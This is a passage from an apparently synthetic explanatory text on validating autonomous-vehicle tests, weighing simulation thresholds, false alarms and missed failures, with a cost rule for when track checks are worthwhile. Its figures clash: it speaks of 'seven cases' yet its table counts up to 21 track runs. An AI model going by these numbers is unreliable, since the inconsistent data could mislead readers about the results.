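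### False alarms and missed failures

A tester can allow for all these errors by raising the threshold during the search and checking every run that falls below it. In the example with a 1 m rule and a δ of 0.8 m, checking every run below 1.8 m would miss no real failures. The rule stays at 1 m, and the higher threshold only determines which runs to check.

The GoMentum results show how the number of false alarms grows. Suppose the team had taken to the track only those of the seven cases whose simulated distance was below a chosen value:

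| Threshold on simulated distance (m) | Track runs | Real failures found | Real failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5.0 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 5.9 | 21 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Finding the sixth failure takes 13 more track runs, 12 of which are false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a check costs compared with a missed failure. If a check costs K, a missed failure costs L, and the run fails in reality with probability p, skipping the check has an expected cost of pL, so the check is worthwhile when p is greater than K/L.

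On the GoMentum track, p was about 63% for simulated failures and 7% for simulated passes. If a missed failure costs ten times as much as a track run, K/L is 10%, and only the simulated failures are worth testing on the track. If it costs 50 times as much, K/L is 2%, and the simulated passes are worth testing too.

A track run there took about 2.6 hours of staff time, including set-up, whereas one of SimFusion's detailed simulations of the pedestrian scenario took about half a minute of computing. A tester with access to both can therefore set a high threshold for rerunning a test in the detailed simulator and a much lower one for repeating it on the track.
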